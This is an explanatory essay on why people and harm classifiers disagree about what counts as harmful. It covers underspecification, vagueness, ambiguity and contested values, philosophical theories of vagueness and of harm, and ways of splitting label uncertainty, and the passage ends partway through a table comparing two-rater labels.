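# Vagueness and missing data as sources of disagreement about harm

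## Why classifiers and people disagree about what is harmful

A harm classifier is a program that sorts items, such as social media posts, user requests or chatbot replies, into harmful and harmless. Platforms use classifiers to moderate content, and AI developers use them to filter training data, screen a chatbot's replies before users see them, and score its behaviour. Most classifiers are trained on labelled examples. Annotators, also called raters, label each item in a sample, and training adjusts the classifier until its output matches their labels. Annotators may be people or language models.

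Raters often disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues had five language models label the same chatbot answers about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 percent of the answers. The models were older ones, from the GPT-4o and Qwen families, but earlier work had found that people disagree on safety labels more than models do.

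In some AI safety proposals, a developer trains several models of harm on the same labels, and when the models disagree about a new case, the system treats it as ambiguous and asks a person. This is called "ambiguity detection", although it flags any case on which the models disagree, whatever the reason. The reason matters because a few more labels would resolve some disagreements, while others would remain however many labels were added.

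### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled items. The harmful ones all involve violence, such as a stabbing, an assault or a threat to burn down a house. The harmless ones are recipes, travel tips and football scores. A classifier trained on this set could learn the rule "harmful means violent", or it could equally learn "harmful means damaging to someone's interests", where a person's interests are the things she has a stake in, such as her health, money or reputation. Both rules label all 1,000 items correctly. Each is a harm hypothesis, a candidate rule for sorting cases into harmful and harmless that fits the labels seen so far.

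The next item is an email that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings. The violence rule classifies it as harmless and the interests rule as harmful. The 1,000 items give no reason to prefer either answer, but five labelled fraud cases would. If raters mark all five harmful, the violence rule gets all five wrong and can be rejected. This would not prove the interests rule, because "violent or illegal" also fits every label so far. Those two rules disagree about a cruel but lawful eviction, so choosing between them would require labels on evictions.

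This state, in which the training data fit several hypotheses that disagree on new cases, is called underspecification. In the standard reference, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning items from the same source that the developer kept back for testing. They repeatedly trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes a model's random starting point). In every area, models with matching test scores behaved differently on stress tests, which probe a model with specially chosen inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats underspecification as a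 matter of degree, which increases with the number of ways to fit the data while making different predictions on new kinds of item.

Models can also agree and all be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with the case of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so any model that fitted those images well would have used it, and all such models would fail together on a patient without ink. A detector that looks for disagreement between models would miss this failure. Agreement among harm classifiers is therefore weak evidence that their labels specify the intended concept of harm.

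### A case that splits the raters

Five labels could settle the fraud question only because people agree about fraud, but they can disagree about a sarcastic insult between friends. Suppose two old friends tease each other constantly, and when one turns up an hour late, the other posts, "Great timekeeping, genius." In this example, 200 raters read the exchange, know that the two are friends, and split evenly on whether the post is harmful.

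More raters would make the estimate of this split more precise but would not change the split itself. With 200 randomly chosen raters, the estimate of 50 percent has a margin of about seven points either way, and with 2,000 the margin shrinks to about two. A classifier can learn the label distribution, which is the share of a population of raters that would give an item each label, as closely as the developer's budget allows. It then correctly predicts that half of all raters would call the post harmful. Statisticians call uncertainty that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, and the spread that remains in the labels aleatoric uncertainty.

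Many datasets keep only the majority label, the single most common answer. For this post, the 201st rater would decide it alone.

### Vague, ambiguous and contested

An even split has several possible explanations. One is vagueness, in which a word has a single meaning with no sharp boundary, so that some cases are neither clearly in nor clearly out. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the textbook example "tall": everyone knows what property the word picks out, and there is no height at which a person starts to have it. In the same way, all 200 raters might take "harmful" to mean "emotionally hurtful" and simply find that a small sting from a friend sits at the edge. (Philosophers have rival theories of what makes an edge unclear.)

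The split could also come from ambiguity, where one word or rule has several distinct meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things. Half the raters may be asking whether the friend meant to hurt, and the other half whether the latecomer ended up worse off. "Harm" also has different meanings in law and everyday speech. The legal philosopher Feinberg observed that harm in the usual legal sense requires a human being, either the person harmed or someone else, to invade that person's interest, whereas an earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense.

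Attempts to define harm precisely still leave a choice between meanings. According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted definition compares how well off a person is with how well off she would have been had the agent not acted. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) bases its own measure of harm on the same comparison. Anyone using this definition still has to decide whether failing to help counts as harm and which default action to compare against. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) reports that the comparative account faces counterexamples that "seem fatal", while *Counterfactual harm* argues that a proper causal analysis resolves them. The proposal for the EU's AI Act relies heavily on the word, with more than 29 uses of "harm" or "harmful" by *Quantifying Harm*'s count.

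Finally, "harmful" may be a contested concept, meaning that people disagree about how to apply it properly because they hold different values. One rater thinks that mockery wears people down however close the friendship, and another thinks that friends should be free to be rude to each other. Both are sure of their view, and each understands what the other means.

Oesterling and colleagues describe a possible real example in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat and ringed by an ice wall, and the chatbot answers warmly about the wonders of nature and changes the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues claim no causal link between age and values, and the ratings alone cannot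 rule out that the two groups read the word "safe" differently.

"Harmful" is ambiguous, vague and dependent on values. Even when it means emotional harm specifically, its boundary is still vague, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues note, and making that boundary more precise requires value judgments. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is unclear, and any clearer wording would favour one understanding of those ideals over another. They therefore call the line between unclear rules and differing values blurry.

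### Missing context and plain error

Raters may also disagree because they lack context or make errors, neither of which has to do with the concept. If nobody had told the 200 raters that the two people were friends, some would have imagined the jibe coming from a stranger or a boss. Raters also misread, get tired, click the wrong box or misunderstand the task. In DICES, raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some marked harmless replies unsafe because the user had written something nasty.

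*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) counts the causes of disagreement about offensiveness. A trained linguist went through 2,574 tweets on which five crowd-workers had disagreed and assigned each a main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (personal views, attitudes to swearing or threats) | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguity (including sarcasm and wordplay) | 503 | 20% |
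| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | 12 | under 1% |

The table makes the causes of disagreement look more distinct than they were. About 40 percent of the tweets had more than one cause, and a second linguist who labelled 200 of them agreed with the first only moderately (a kappa score of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The first linguist worked only from the text, without questioning the raters, and tended to infer personal bias when a tweet touched a divisive topic. The "subjectivity" category covers both vague and contested cases. The figure for sloppiness is tiny partly because strict quality control had already removed careless workers from the dataset.

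In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three expert raters answered a series of questions about what Reddit comments implied, then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments to explain them. Their exact agreement had ranged from 34 to 82 percent, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted different but equally correct answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different interpretations that each side accepted as valid.

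Errors by at least one rater caused disagreement on 2 to 21 percent of the Reddit comments, depending on the question, whereas the linguist attributed under 1 percent of the disputed tweets to sloppiness. The two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and the Reddit questions were more intricate, but outsiders who read only the finished labels may well miss slips that raters recognise as their own. The Reddit study covered only comments that all three raters already considered toxic, so it helps explain why people disagree over what an insult implies, but not why they disagree over whether something is an insult.

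### Four meanings of "more labels"

Whether more labels would resolve a disagreement depends on its cause and on which labels the developer collects. "More labels" can mean four different things.

- Labels on new kinds of item. Raters judge cases that the training set lacked, as with the five frauds. This is the cure for underspecification, provided that the raters broadly agree about the new cases.
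- More raters per item. Extra raters outvote random slips and pin down the label distribution. They measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different raters give an item the same label. For the sarcastic insult they only confirm the split.
- The same rater asked again. This measures intra-annotator agreement, or how often a rater repeats her own earlier label. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a finding that raters answer inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks.
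- Labels under a clearer rule, or with more context. The item stays the same while the instructions or the background information improve.

Asking raters the same question twice can separate explanations that look identical in a single round. If half the raters call an insult harmful today and many change their answer next month, the case is probably borderline for each of them, or they weren't paying attention. If nearly everyone repeats their answer, the raters form two groups with settled views. A clearer rule then helps show why the groups disagree. If the rule defines "harmful" as "intended to demean", disagreement over the word's meaning should shrink, but people who disagree about the ethics of teasing may follow the rule and still think the rule is wrong.

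Clearer rules can settle some disagreements. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of romance video games, found that two types of boundary case accounted for most disagreements in its pilot round, one of them harsh criticism of a product. The researchers wrote a rule based on the target of the criticism, so "this banner is garbage" is not toxic but "the people who made this banner are garbage" is. Raters need very little judgement to apply this rule. However, a rater who thinks the first remark is also toxic must still label it as not toxic, so the labels don't record her view.

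### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A developer who mistakes underspecification for a dispute about values misses an easy fix. If two models diverge on fraud and the developer concludes that society is undecided, pensioners go unprotected when five more labels would have resolved the disagreement. The opposite mistake is harder to notice because it looks like diligence. The developer buys thousands of extra ratings of sarcastic insults, the raters stay split nearly in half, and the developer adds the majority label to the training set as though the question had a settled answer.

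*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) separates disagreement by type of task. In grammatical labelling, disagreement usually comes from unclear guidelines, and raters can resolve it through discussion. In judging offensiveness, subjectivity is part of the task, so researchers should measure disagreement rather than settle it by "coin-flipping" or throw out the disputed items. This is a sound default, but the game-fan study shows that unclear guidelines can also cause a good share of disagreement about toxicity. Oesterling and colleagues instead classify disagreement by cause. They recommend better training and quality control for errors, redrafting for ambiguous rules, and deliberation for differences in values. They object to majority voting because it treats all of these the same way.

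Gur-Arieh and colleagues name two problems that arise when a system forces a label. "Loss of residuals" means that the gray zone disappears, because whoever uses the label next can't tell a borderline case from a clear one. "Normative smuggling" means presenting a value choice as a neutral reading of a word.

Published definitions differ on whether sarcasm is toxic. *ToxicTone* (2025), a dataset of Mandarin speech, lists sarcasm among the forms of toxicity. *ValueScope* (2024), a study of norms in online communities, told its raters that sarcasm tries to be funny and is "not actually insulting", although the far end of the same rating scale reads "implicitly insulting". *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) counts sarcasm as toxic when it aims to belittle a particular person or group. If someone tells a friend "Great timekeeping, genius",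 the remark is toxic under the first definition, not an insult under the second, and toxic under the third only if the speaker meant to belittle the friend. A classifier trained on any one of these definitions would give a confident answer, and its users could not tell that a different definition could have reversed it.

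## Philosophical accounts of why "harm" has unclear cases

Suppose a chatbot can recommend any of 10,001 exercise routines. The first seriously injures none of every 10,000 people who follow it, each later routine injures one more than the routine before it, and everybody knows these numbers. Recommending the first routine is harmless, and recommending the last, which injures everyone, is harmful. One extra injury in 10,000 surely can't turn harmless advice into harmful advice. But anyone who accepts this at every step must conclude that recommending the last routine is harmless too.

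Philosophers call such a row a sorites series. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, gives the classic version, which goes back to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides. It starts from the premise that a man with no hair is bald and adds one hair at a time until it concludes that a man with a million hairs is bald. The starting premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the fault must lie in the logic or in the step premise, which for the routines is that one more injury never makes the difference. Theories of vagueness disagree about where the fault lies, and they have different consequences for a developer who asks more raters about the middle of the row. Suppose all raters call a routine harmless if it injures 100 people or fewer and harmful if it injures 200 or more, and split over the rest.

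### A boundary nobody can find

Epistemicists, the best known of whom is Timothy Williamson, keep ordinary logic and reject the step premise. They hold that the row contains a last harmless routine. If that routine injures 137 people, for example, the one that injures 138 is harmful. Williamson calls vagueness "a purely epistemic phenomenon", and on this view borderline cases are cases of unavoidable ignorance. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order?* attributes to him the claim that a language has one uniquely correct sharp interpretation.

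Williamson argues that nobody could find the boundary because its position depends on how people use the word "harmful". If they had used it slightly differently, the boundary might have fallen at 136, and nobody would have noticed the change. Someone who believes that routine 137 is harmless is therefore right only by luck and does not know it is harmless. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, accept the sharp boundary for the sake of argument but still find this explanation unsatisfactory. It relies on a demanding principle, that a person knows something only if she would not easily have gone wrong had her words meant something slightly different.

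Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argued that epistemicists must give reasons to believe that sharp boundaries exist and explain why people have no clear idea even of what finding one would involve. He added that doing both well would make the theory very competitive, given the state of its rivals. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*, doubt that epistemicists can do this, arguing that some kinds of vagueness don't fit Williamson's model of inexact knowledge at all. A chapter that shares Wright's title, *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, gives the example of deliberate approximation, as in "roughly six feet tall". It proposes that a case is borderline when two people can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

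If Williamson is right, routine 150 has a correct label, but the developer has no way to find out what it is. Ratings record how people use the word, and that use determines where the boundary lies, but nobody knows the rule that leads from one to the other. A poll of a million people would locate very precisely the point where half the raters switch, but the boundary could still be somewhere else. The epistemicist's uncertainty concerns a real fact, but more ratings do not reduce it, so it is not "epistemic" in the statisticians' sense.

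### Truth on every sharpening

Fine took vagueness to be a shortage of meaning and illustrated this with invented words for numbers. If "nice" applies to every number above 15 and to no number below 13, then 13, 14 and 15 are undecided, and "nice" is vague. A word with two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", would be ambiguous, because it would have too much meaning. Asking whether 14 is nice in the vague sense is pointless, because there is nothing more to find out.

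Speakers can sharpen a vague word by drawing a precise line where its meaning allows one. For "harmful", the line could fall anywhere between routines 100 and 200, but not at 5,000, because that routine already counts as harmful under the word's meaning. On Fine's account, called supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening the meaning allows, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Routine 300 is harmful" is therefore true, and "routine 150 is harmful" is neither true nor false.

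Under supervaluationism, the step premise is false because every sharpening contains a last harmless routine. That routine differs from one sharpening to the next, so no single routine marks the boundary. Critics find it hard to accept that there can be a last harmless routine when no particular routine is the last. Fine replied with an analogy to ambiguity. "Either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution, even if John went to only one of them and neither half of the sentence is true on both meanings. Fine has since moved away from supervaluationism and proposed an approach on which vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases and not to any single case.

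On Fine's 1975 account, asking more raters about routine 150 can't uncover an answer, because there isn't one. People can settle the case only by making what Fine called "an appropriate linguistic decision". A rater may make such a decision by applying a label, but the label can't be evidence of a decision that nobody had already made.

The boundaries of the disputed zone are vague too. For example, it may be unclear whether routine 101 is disputed or clearly harmless. Fine thought that most ordinary vague words have borderline cases of being borderline, and that people's intuitions fail after two or three such levels. Adding a third button marked "unclear" to a labelling form would therefore replace one vague boundary with two.

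### Degrees of truth

On a degree theory, sentences can be partly true. A *Primer on Vagueness* posted to a mailing list for logicians gives the example of Harry, who is borderline bald. "Harry is bald" is perhaps neither fully true nor false, so it might take a value between 0 and 1. The simplest version, which Dorr (2005) sets out in *Vagueness and many-valued logic*, has only one value between true and false. An "or" sentence is true only if one of its halves is, so if routine 150 is a borderline case, "routine 150 is harmful or it isn't" is not true, although it is true on Fine's theory.

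Suppose the degree to which a routine is harmless falls evenly from 1 at routine 100 to 0 at routine 200, or 0.01 per step. In one standard version of the theory, the step "if this routine is harmless, so is the next" then has a truth value of 0.99 between 100 and 200, and 1 everywhere else. Each step is at least almost completely true, which explains why people are tempted to accept it. But the losses of 0.01 add up to 1 over a hundred steps, so by routine 200 the argument no longer supports its conclusion at all.

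Fine's main objection was that degrees of truth ignore the logical links between borderline cases. Routine 151 is more dangerous than routine 150, so "routine 150 is harmful and routine 151 is not" should be plainly false. But "150 is harmful" has the value 0.5 and "151 is not harmful" has the value 0.49. The usual rule gives an "and" sentence the lower of its two values, which makes this one nearly half true. On Fine's account it is false, because every sharpening that makes 150 harmful also makes 151 harmful. He also doubted that a single scale makes sense for words with many dimensions, such as "chair" or "game". Harm has many dimensions too, including severity, likelihood, consent and the number of victims.

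In degree theories, an item can be partly harmful. Its degree of harmfulness is a different quantity from the share of raters who call it harmful, though the two are easy to confuse. If every rater thinks an item is slightly more harmful than not and must answer yes or no, the share is 100 percent, though the item may be only 55 percent harmful. If half the raters are sure an item is harmful and the other half are sure it isn't, the share is 50 percent, though nobody thinks the item is half harmful. More labels make the estimate of the share more precise, but they don't test whether the share equals the degree.

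### Cases the word was never made for

A word can lack a boundary even when no borderline case exists yet. Fine's example is a world in which every man has either a full head of hair or none at all. "Bald" has no borderline cases there, but it could have them. Fine compared the difference between actual and possible borderline cases to the distinction Friedrich Waismann drew in 1945 between vagueness and open texture. H. L. A. Hart later brought open texture into the philosophy of law. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but its drafters may never have thought about an electric toy car, so a judge who rules on the toy has to make a choice.

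Welch argues in *Vagueness and Inductive Molding* that people coin words for particular purposes, and that their practice doesn't automatically settle every other case. For example, there may be no fact about whether a man with 229 hairs is bald. The same could happen with "harm" if every known routine injured either fewer than 50 people or more than 500, and then one that injured 150 appeared. A community can still reason from the clear cases to the new one and extend the word, which gradually narrows the gap, though Welch doesn't claim that this removes vagueness altogether.

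Of these accounts, open texture gives labels the largest role. If raters call routine 150 harmful and other people adopt their verdict, the raters have helped to fix what "harmful" means. But they could reasonably have gone the other way, and a second group of raters might have done so. Open-texture cases have no existing answer for labels to convey, unlike the email fraud, where people already had an answer that could be conveyed with five labels.

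### Sharpenings and harm hypotheses

Fine's test for truth closely resembles ambiguity detection. Fine counts a case as clear if all admissible sharpenings agree about it, and a detector does so if all harm hypotheses agree. Removing sharpenings or hypotheses can make more cases clear, but never fewer. Fine described his theory as "a sort of principle of non-pedantry", since it counts a sentence as true when it is true whichever precise meaning the speaker has in mind. A detector likewise ignores differences between hypotheses that don't affect the case being classified.

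The difference between missing data and vagueness shows up as the developer adds labels. Suppose she starts by labelling routine 20 harmless and routine 900 harmful. A cut-off anywhere between them fits both labels, so the models disagree about almost everything in that range. Labels for routines 100 and 200 then narrow the cut-off to somewhere between those two. The harm hypotheses now match the admissible sharpenings, and the detector flags the routines that have no settled answer.

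Now the developer asks 100 raters about routine 150. They split 51 to 49, so the majority label, "harmful", goes into the training set. Every rule with a cut-off above 150 contradicts that label. The remaining models all classify routine 160 as harmful, so the detector stops flagging it. But the meaning of the word hasn't changed. Someone who draws the line at 170 is still using "harmful" correctly, and raters would still split over routine 160.

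On Fine's account, the sharpenings remain because the ways people can make an expression more precise are already part of its meaning. A complete record of how people use "harmful" would show that they accept lines at 120, 150 and 170, so all three sharpenings would remain. Harm hypotheses are rules that the developer hasn't yet ruled out, whereas sharpenings are rules that the language allows. Usage can reduce the number of sharpenings only by changing the word's meaning, for example if a platform enforced a cut-off of 150 for years and the public adopted it.

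Some harm hypotheses also don't match any sharpening because they are mistakes. No competent speaker would accept the rule that only violence is harmful as a sharpening, for example. The models can also all share an error, as when skin-cancer classifiers relied on ink marks. Sharpenings can't all be wrong in this way, because on Fine's theory their agreement makes a sentence true. An epistemicist would instead say that one hypothesis is correct, but the labels needed to identify it don't exist.

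### Disputes over the core of a concept

So far the disputed cases have been at the edge of a word whose clear cases everyone accepts, but Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, examined words whose central meaning is in dispute. He imagined a sport with no points or judges, in which "the champions" are the team that plays the game best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and the supporters of each sincerely believe their own team is the true champion. They know what their rivals admire and offer real arguments, but no score can end the dispute. His real examples were art, democracy, social justice and following a religion.

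Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. Harm clearly meets only three of them.

| Gallie's condition | Does harm meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept credits some valued achievement | Only in reverse, since "harmful" condemns |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: severity, likelihood, consent, number of victims |
| People can rank the parts in different orders | Yes: some put bodily injury first, others humiliation |
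| New circumstances change it in unpredictable ways | Yes: nobody in 1956 could have ruled on cloned voices |
| Each side knows that others contest its use | Often in politics, but raters working alone may not know |
| All uses descend from an exemplar that every side accepts | Doubtful: plain injuries come closest |
| Rivalry between uses plausibly helps to sustain or improve the exemplar's achievement | Hard to apply, since harm is not an achievement |

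Gallie admitted that none of his own examples fitted his conditions perfectly. Art, for example, has many independent traditions rather than a single exemplar. But harm's lack of an exemplar still matters, because Gallie used that condition to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones, where people unknowingly use one word for two different things. If nothing serves as an exemplar for harm, two raters who disagree about teasing may be talking about different things. "Harm" is therefore contested in the ordinary sense, but Gallie's stricter label fits it poorly.

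His treatment of moral words shows how values enter. One person says that a man was a good husband. Another agrees that he was faithful, sober and hard-working and never raised his voice, but hesitates to call him a good husband. They agree on the facts but disagree about what makes a husband good. The same problem arises in judging harm, because deciding whether someone has ended up worse off requires a view of what is good for her.

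Gallie contrasted contested concepts with rival scientific hypotheses. Scientists accept, at least roughly, some common methods for choosing between hypotheses, so most theories eventually lose, whereas a contested concept never suffers "a definite or judicial knock-out". Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, argues that disagreement is a defining feature of certain concepts, such as "competence" and "professionalism" in medical training, although people treat it as a problem that sharper definitions or better data will solve. Gallie still thought argument was useful, because a good argument can have force even for people it fails to convert and can give a waverer a sound reason to change sides. A set of labels collected after such an argument might therefore differ from an earlier set for good reasons, even if the two sides are no closer to a final verdict.

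### Rival definitions of harm

People who agree about what is good for someone can still disagree about when an event harms her. The standard approach compares how well off she is with how well off she would have been without the event. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, calls this the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson argues that this account is incompatible with the role harm plays in moral and practical reasoning.

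One difficulty is whether failing to benefit someone counts as harming them. Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so on the comparative account her decision harmed him, which seems wrong. *Counterfactual harm* instead compares Alice's act with a default action. The default is not giving Bob the clubs, so keeping them causes no harm. But someone has to choose the default, and "doing nothing" isn't always suitable. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, mention a person who promises to water a neighbour's plants and then doesn't. If the default is doing nothing, breaking the promise doesn't count as harming the neighbour.

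A second difficulty is pre-emption, in which one event causes a bad outcome that another event would otherwise have caused. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Two camps are close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to massacre the refugees. The drone mistakes the refugees' camp for the rebels', bombs it and kills the refugees. If it had not bombed the camp, the rebels would have killed them all.

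On the counterfactual comparative account, the bombing did not harm the refugees, because they would have been no better off without it. If life has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, they score 0 either way, since the rebels would otherwise have killed them. On the causal account, an event harms someone if it causes a state that is bad for her. The bombing caused the refugees' deaths, which were bad for them, so it harmed them. The verdicts differ even though the facts are the same, including what the rebels would have done.

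The causal account needs a test for causation that works in the massacre case. Under the standard test, the bombing caused the deaths only if they would not have occurred without it, but the rebels would have killed the refugees anyway. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that allows some facts to stay fixed at their actual values. One such fact is that the rebels did not kill the refugees, because the bomb killed them first. If that fact is held fixed and the bombing is removed, the refugees live, so under this definition the bombing caused their deaths. *Counterfactual harm* takes a similar approach to a theft of golf clubs that a second thief would have carried out anyway, by measuring harm along one causal path.

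Beckers and colleagues count an event as harmful, roughly, when it causes a person's outcome to fall below a default level. They accept that people will disagree about the default and regard this as a strength. For example, when a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain, people who disagree about whether she harmed him can be understood as disagreeing about what to compare his death with. This makes the dispute easier to state but doesn't settle which default is right. Nor can we tell from labels on the outcome alone which default each rater had in mind.

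The philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved ones. Hanna defends the comparative account of harm against the problems of omission and pre-emption. De Villiers-Botha replies in *Harm* that the defence fails and that both problems have the same root. Thieme revises the account in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit* so that the comparison includes only certain relevant alternatives to an act. If Bradley is right, a developer would do better to ask raters narrower questions, such as whether an answer causes pain or leaves someone poorer than before.

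*What it means for an event to harm* distinguishes harm in one respect from harm overall, and raters may also differ over which to count. A painful operation that saves a patient's life harms her in one respect but not overall, so two raters could give it opposite labels without disagreeing.

Formal definitions of harm for AI systems also depend on a comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action as harming a person if her outcome is worse than it would have been under another action that is worse on average. The harm rate is the share of people harmed in this way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* uses a default decision as the comparison. The formulas are exact, but their results depend on which alternative or default the designer chooses.

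### Ignorance, context and the price of a definition

Much apparent vagueness may come from missing facts. A routine that injures 150 in 10,000 soldiers might injure 3,000 in 10,000 pensioners, so raters who picture different users would disagree even if they all used the same threshold for harm. Beckers and colleagues give a case where the missing fact is easy to separate from the choice of what to compare an injury with. A self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, gets 10 seconds to react to a warning, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Bob says that he would have found a way to avoid any injury. Crash investigators might be able to settle whether he could have. Even if they found that he could, it would remain open whether to compare his injury with what a skilled driver would have achieved or with the worse crash that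 would have followed had the car done nothing.

A stipulated definition can also settle unclear cases. Gallie described how a philosopher can end a dispute about a word by proposing a meaning that the parties agree to adopt. A platform could declare that advice is harmful if it injures more than 150 people in 10,000. Every routine would then have a clear label, and most classifiers would learn the rule from five examples near the line. But a routine that injures 151 people in 10,000 would be treated differently from one that injures 150 only because of the rule, and people who would have drawn the line elsewhere would dispute the number.

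A precise definition can also conflict with other things people expect of harm. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with an imaginary tuberculosis trial. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | What happens to patients | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
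| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant disease (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

On the counterfactual definition, a treatment harms a patient if the patient does worse on it than they would have done on the alternative. Strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients compared with no treatment, so a doctor who wants to do more good than harm can prescribe them. Weak antibiotics harm the same proportion compared with strong ones, so she can then switch to weak antibiotics for the same reason. But weak antibiotics harm between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients compared with no treatment, so choosing the less harmful option at each step has left her with a more harmful option than the one she started with.

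The figures are ranges because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. A larger trial would not narrow them, since it would still show only one outcome per patient. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm by average outcomes, which never ranks treatments in a circle and makes all three equal here, but this requires a score for every outcome. The ranks used as scores here are only an illustration, and a doctor who scored death far below everything else would rank giving no treatment last.

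Vagueness can also be useful, and a strict definition loses that benefit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that some "fog" in the law, even in traffic rules, can keep people attentive and responsible. Her evidence comes from streets where planners removed some markings and signals, which can lead drivers to slow down, watch other road users more closely and have fewer accidents.

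## What the number and kind of labels can prove

A classifier that scores a post at 0.5 predicts even odds that a rater would call the post harmful. Raters may really split evenly, as they did over the sarcastic insult between friends, or nearly all of them may agree and the classifier may have no basis for predicting which way. Statisticians have worked out that a developer's ability to distinguish these cases depends less on how many labels she collects than on how she spreads them over posts and raters.

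### Dividing the uncertainty in a score

Statisticians often measure uncertainty as entropy. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen rater calls a post harmful. The entropy of a yes-or-no label is then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy of a yes-or-no label is 0 when all raters agree and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they split evenly. If 95 percent of raters agree, it is about 0.29 bits.

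A single score can't be divided, so the developer needs a system that gives several candidate values of p for each post. She could train ten classifiers on the same labels, as in the proposals for ambiguity detection. Write E[·] for the average over the candidates, and p̄ for E[p], the average score. The usual division is

H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + (H(p̄) − E[H(p)]).

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the average score. E[H(p)], the average entropy of the candidates' separate scores, estimates the aleatoric part, the spread among raters. The remainder in brackets estimates the epistemic part. It is zero when all candidates give the same score and grows as their scores differ more.

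If two classifiers both score a post at 0.5, the total uncertainty and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one scores it at 0.95 and the other at 0.05, the total is still 1 bit, but the average entropy is only 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 bits count as epistemic. A detector based on disagreement between classifiers would flag the post only in the second case. Classifiers that have all learned to predict an even split agree with each other, so the detector would miss the posts that divide people most evenly.

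The formula uses only the classifiers' output, not the raters' answers, so ten classifiers that share a mistake would produce a small epistemic part, indicating confidence, and a wrong aleatoric part. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, therefore asked which labels would show that the two parts match the real spread among raters.

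### One label per post, or two

Their example is a model that gives an X-ray a 50 percent chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Doctors might disagree about the scan, or they might all agree while the model fails to tell bones that clearly need a cast from bones that clearly don't. The 50 percent figure doesn't distinguish these two cases, and the same problem arises when a model predicts harm.

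Suppose a classifier scores a large set of posts at 0.5. In world A, every post splits raters 50/50. In world B, half the posts are fraudulent appeals for money, which 95 percent of raters call harmful, and half are genuine charity appeals, which 5 percent call harmful. The classifier can't tell the two kinds of appeal apart.

With one label per post, half the labels are "harmful" in both worlds, since the share in world B is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. Even a million labels on a million different posts would look like coin tosses in either world. A better classifier might learn to separate the frauds from the charities by their wording, and its scores would then move towards 0.95 and 0.05. But as long as the developer's classifier treats the posts alike, she can't tell from single labels whether a better one is possible.

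Now suppose two different raters label each post.

| Answers from two raters | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Both "harmful" | 25% | 45.25% |
| Both "harmless" | 25% | 45.25% |
| One of each | 50% | 9.5% |

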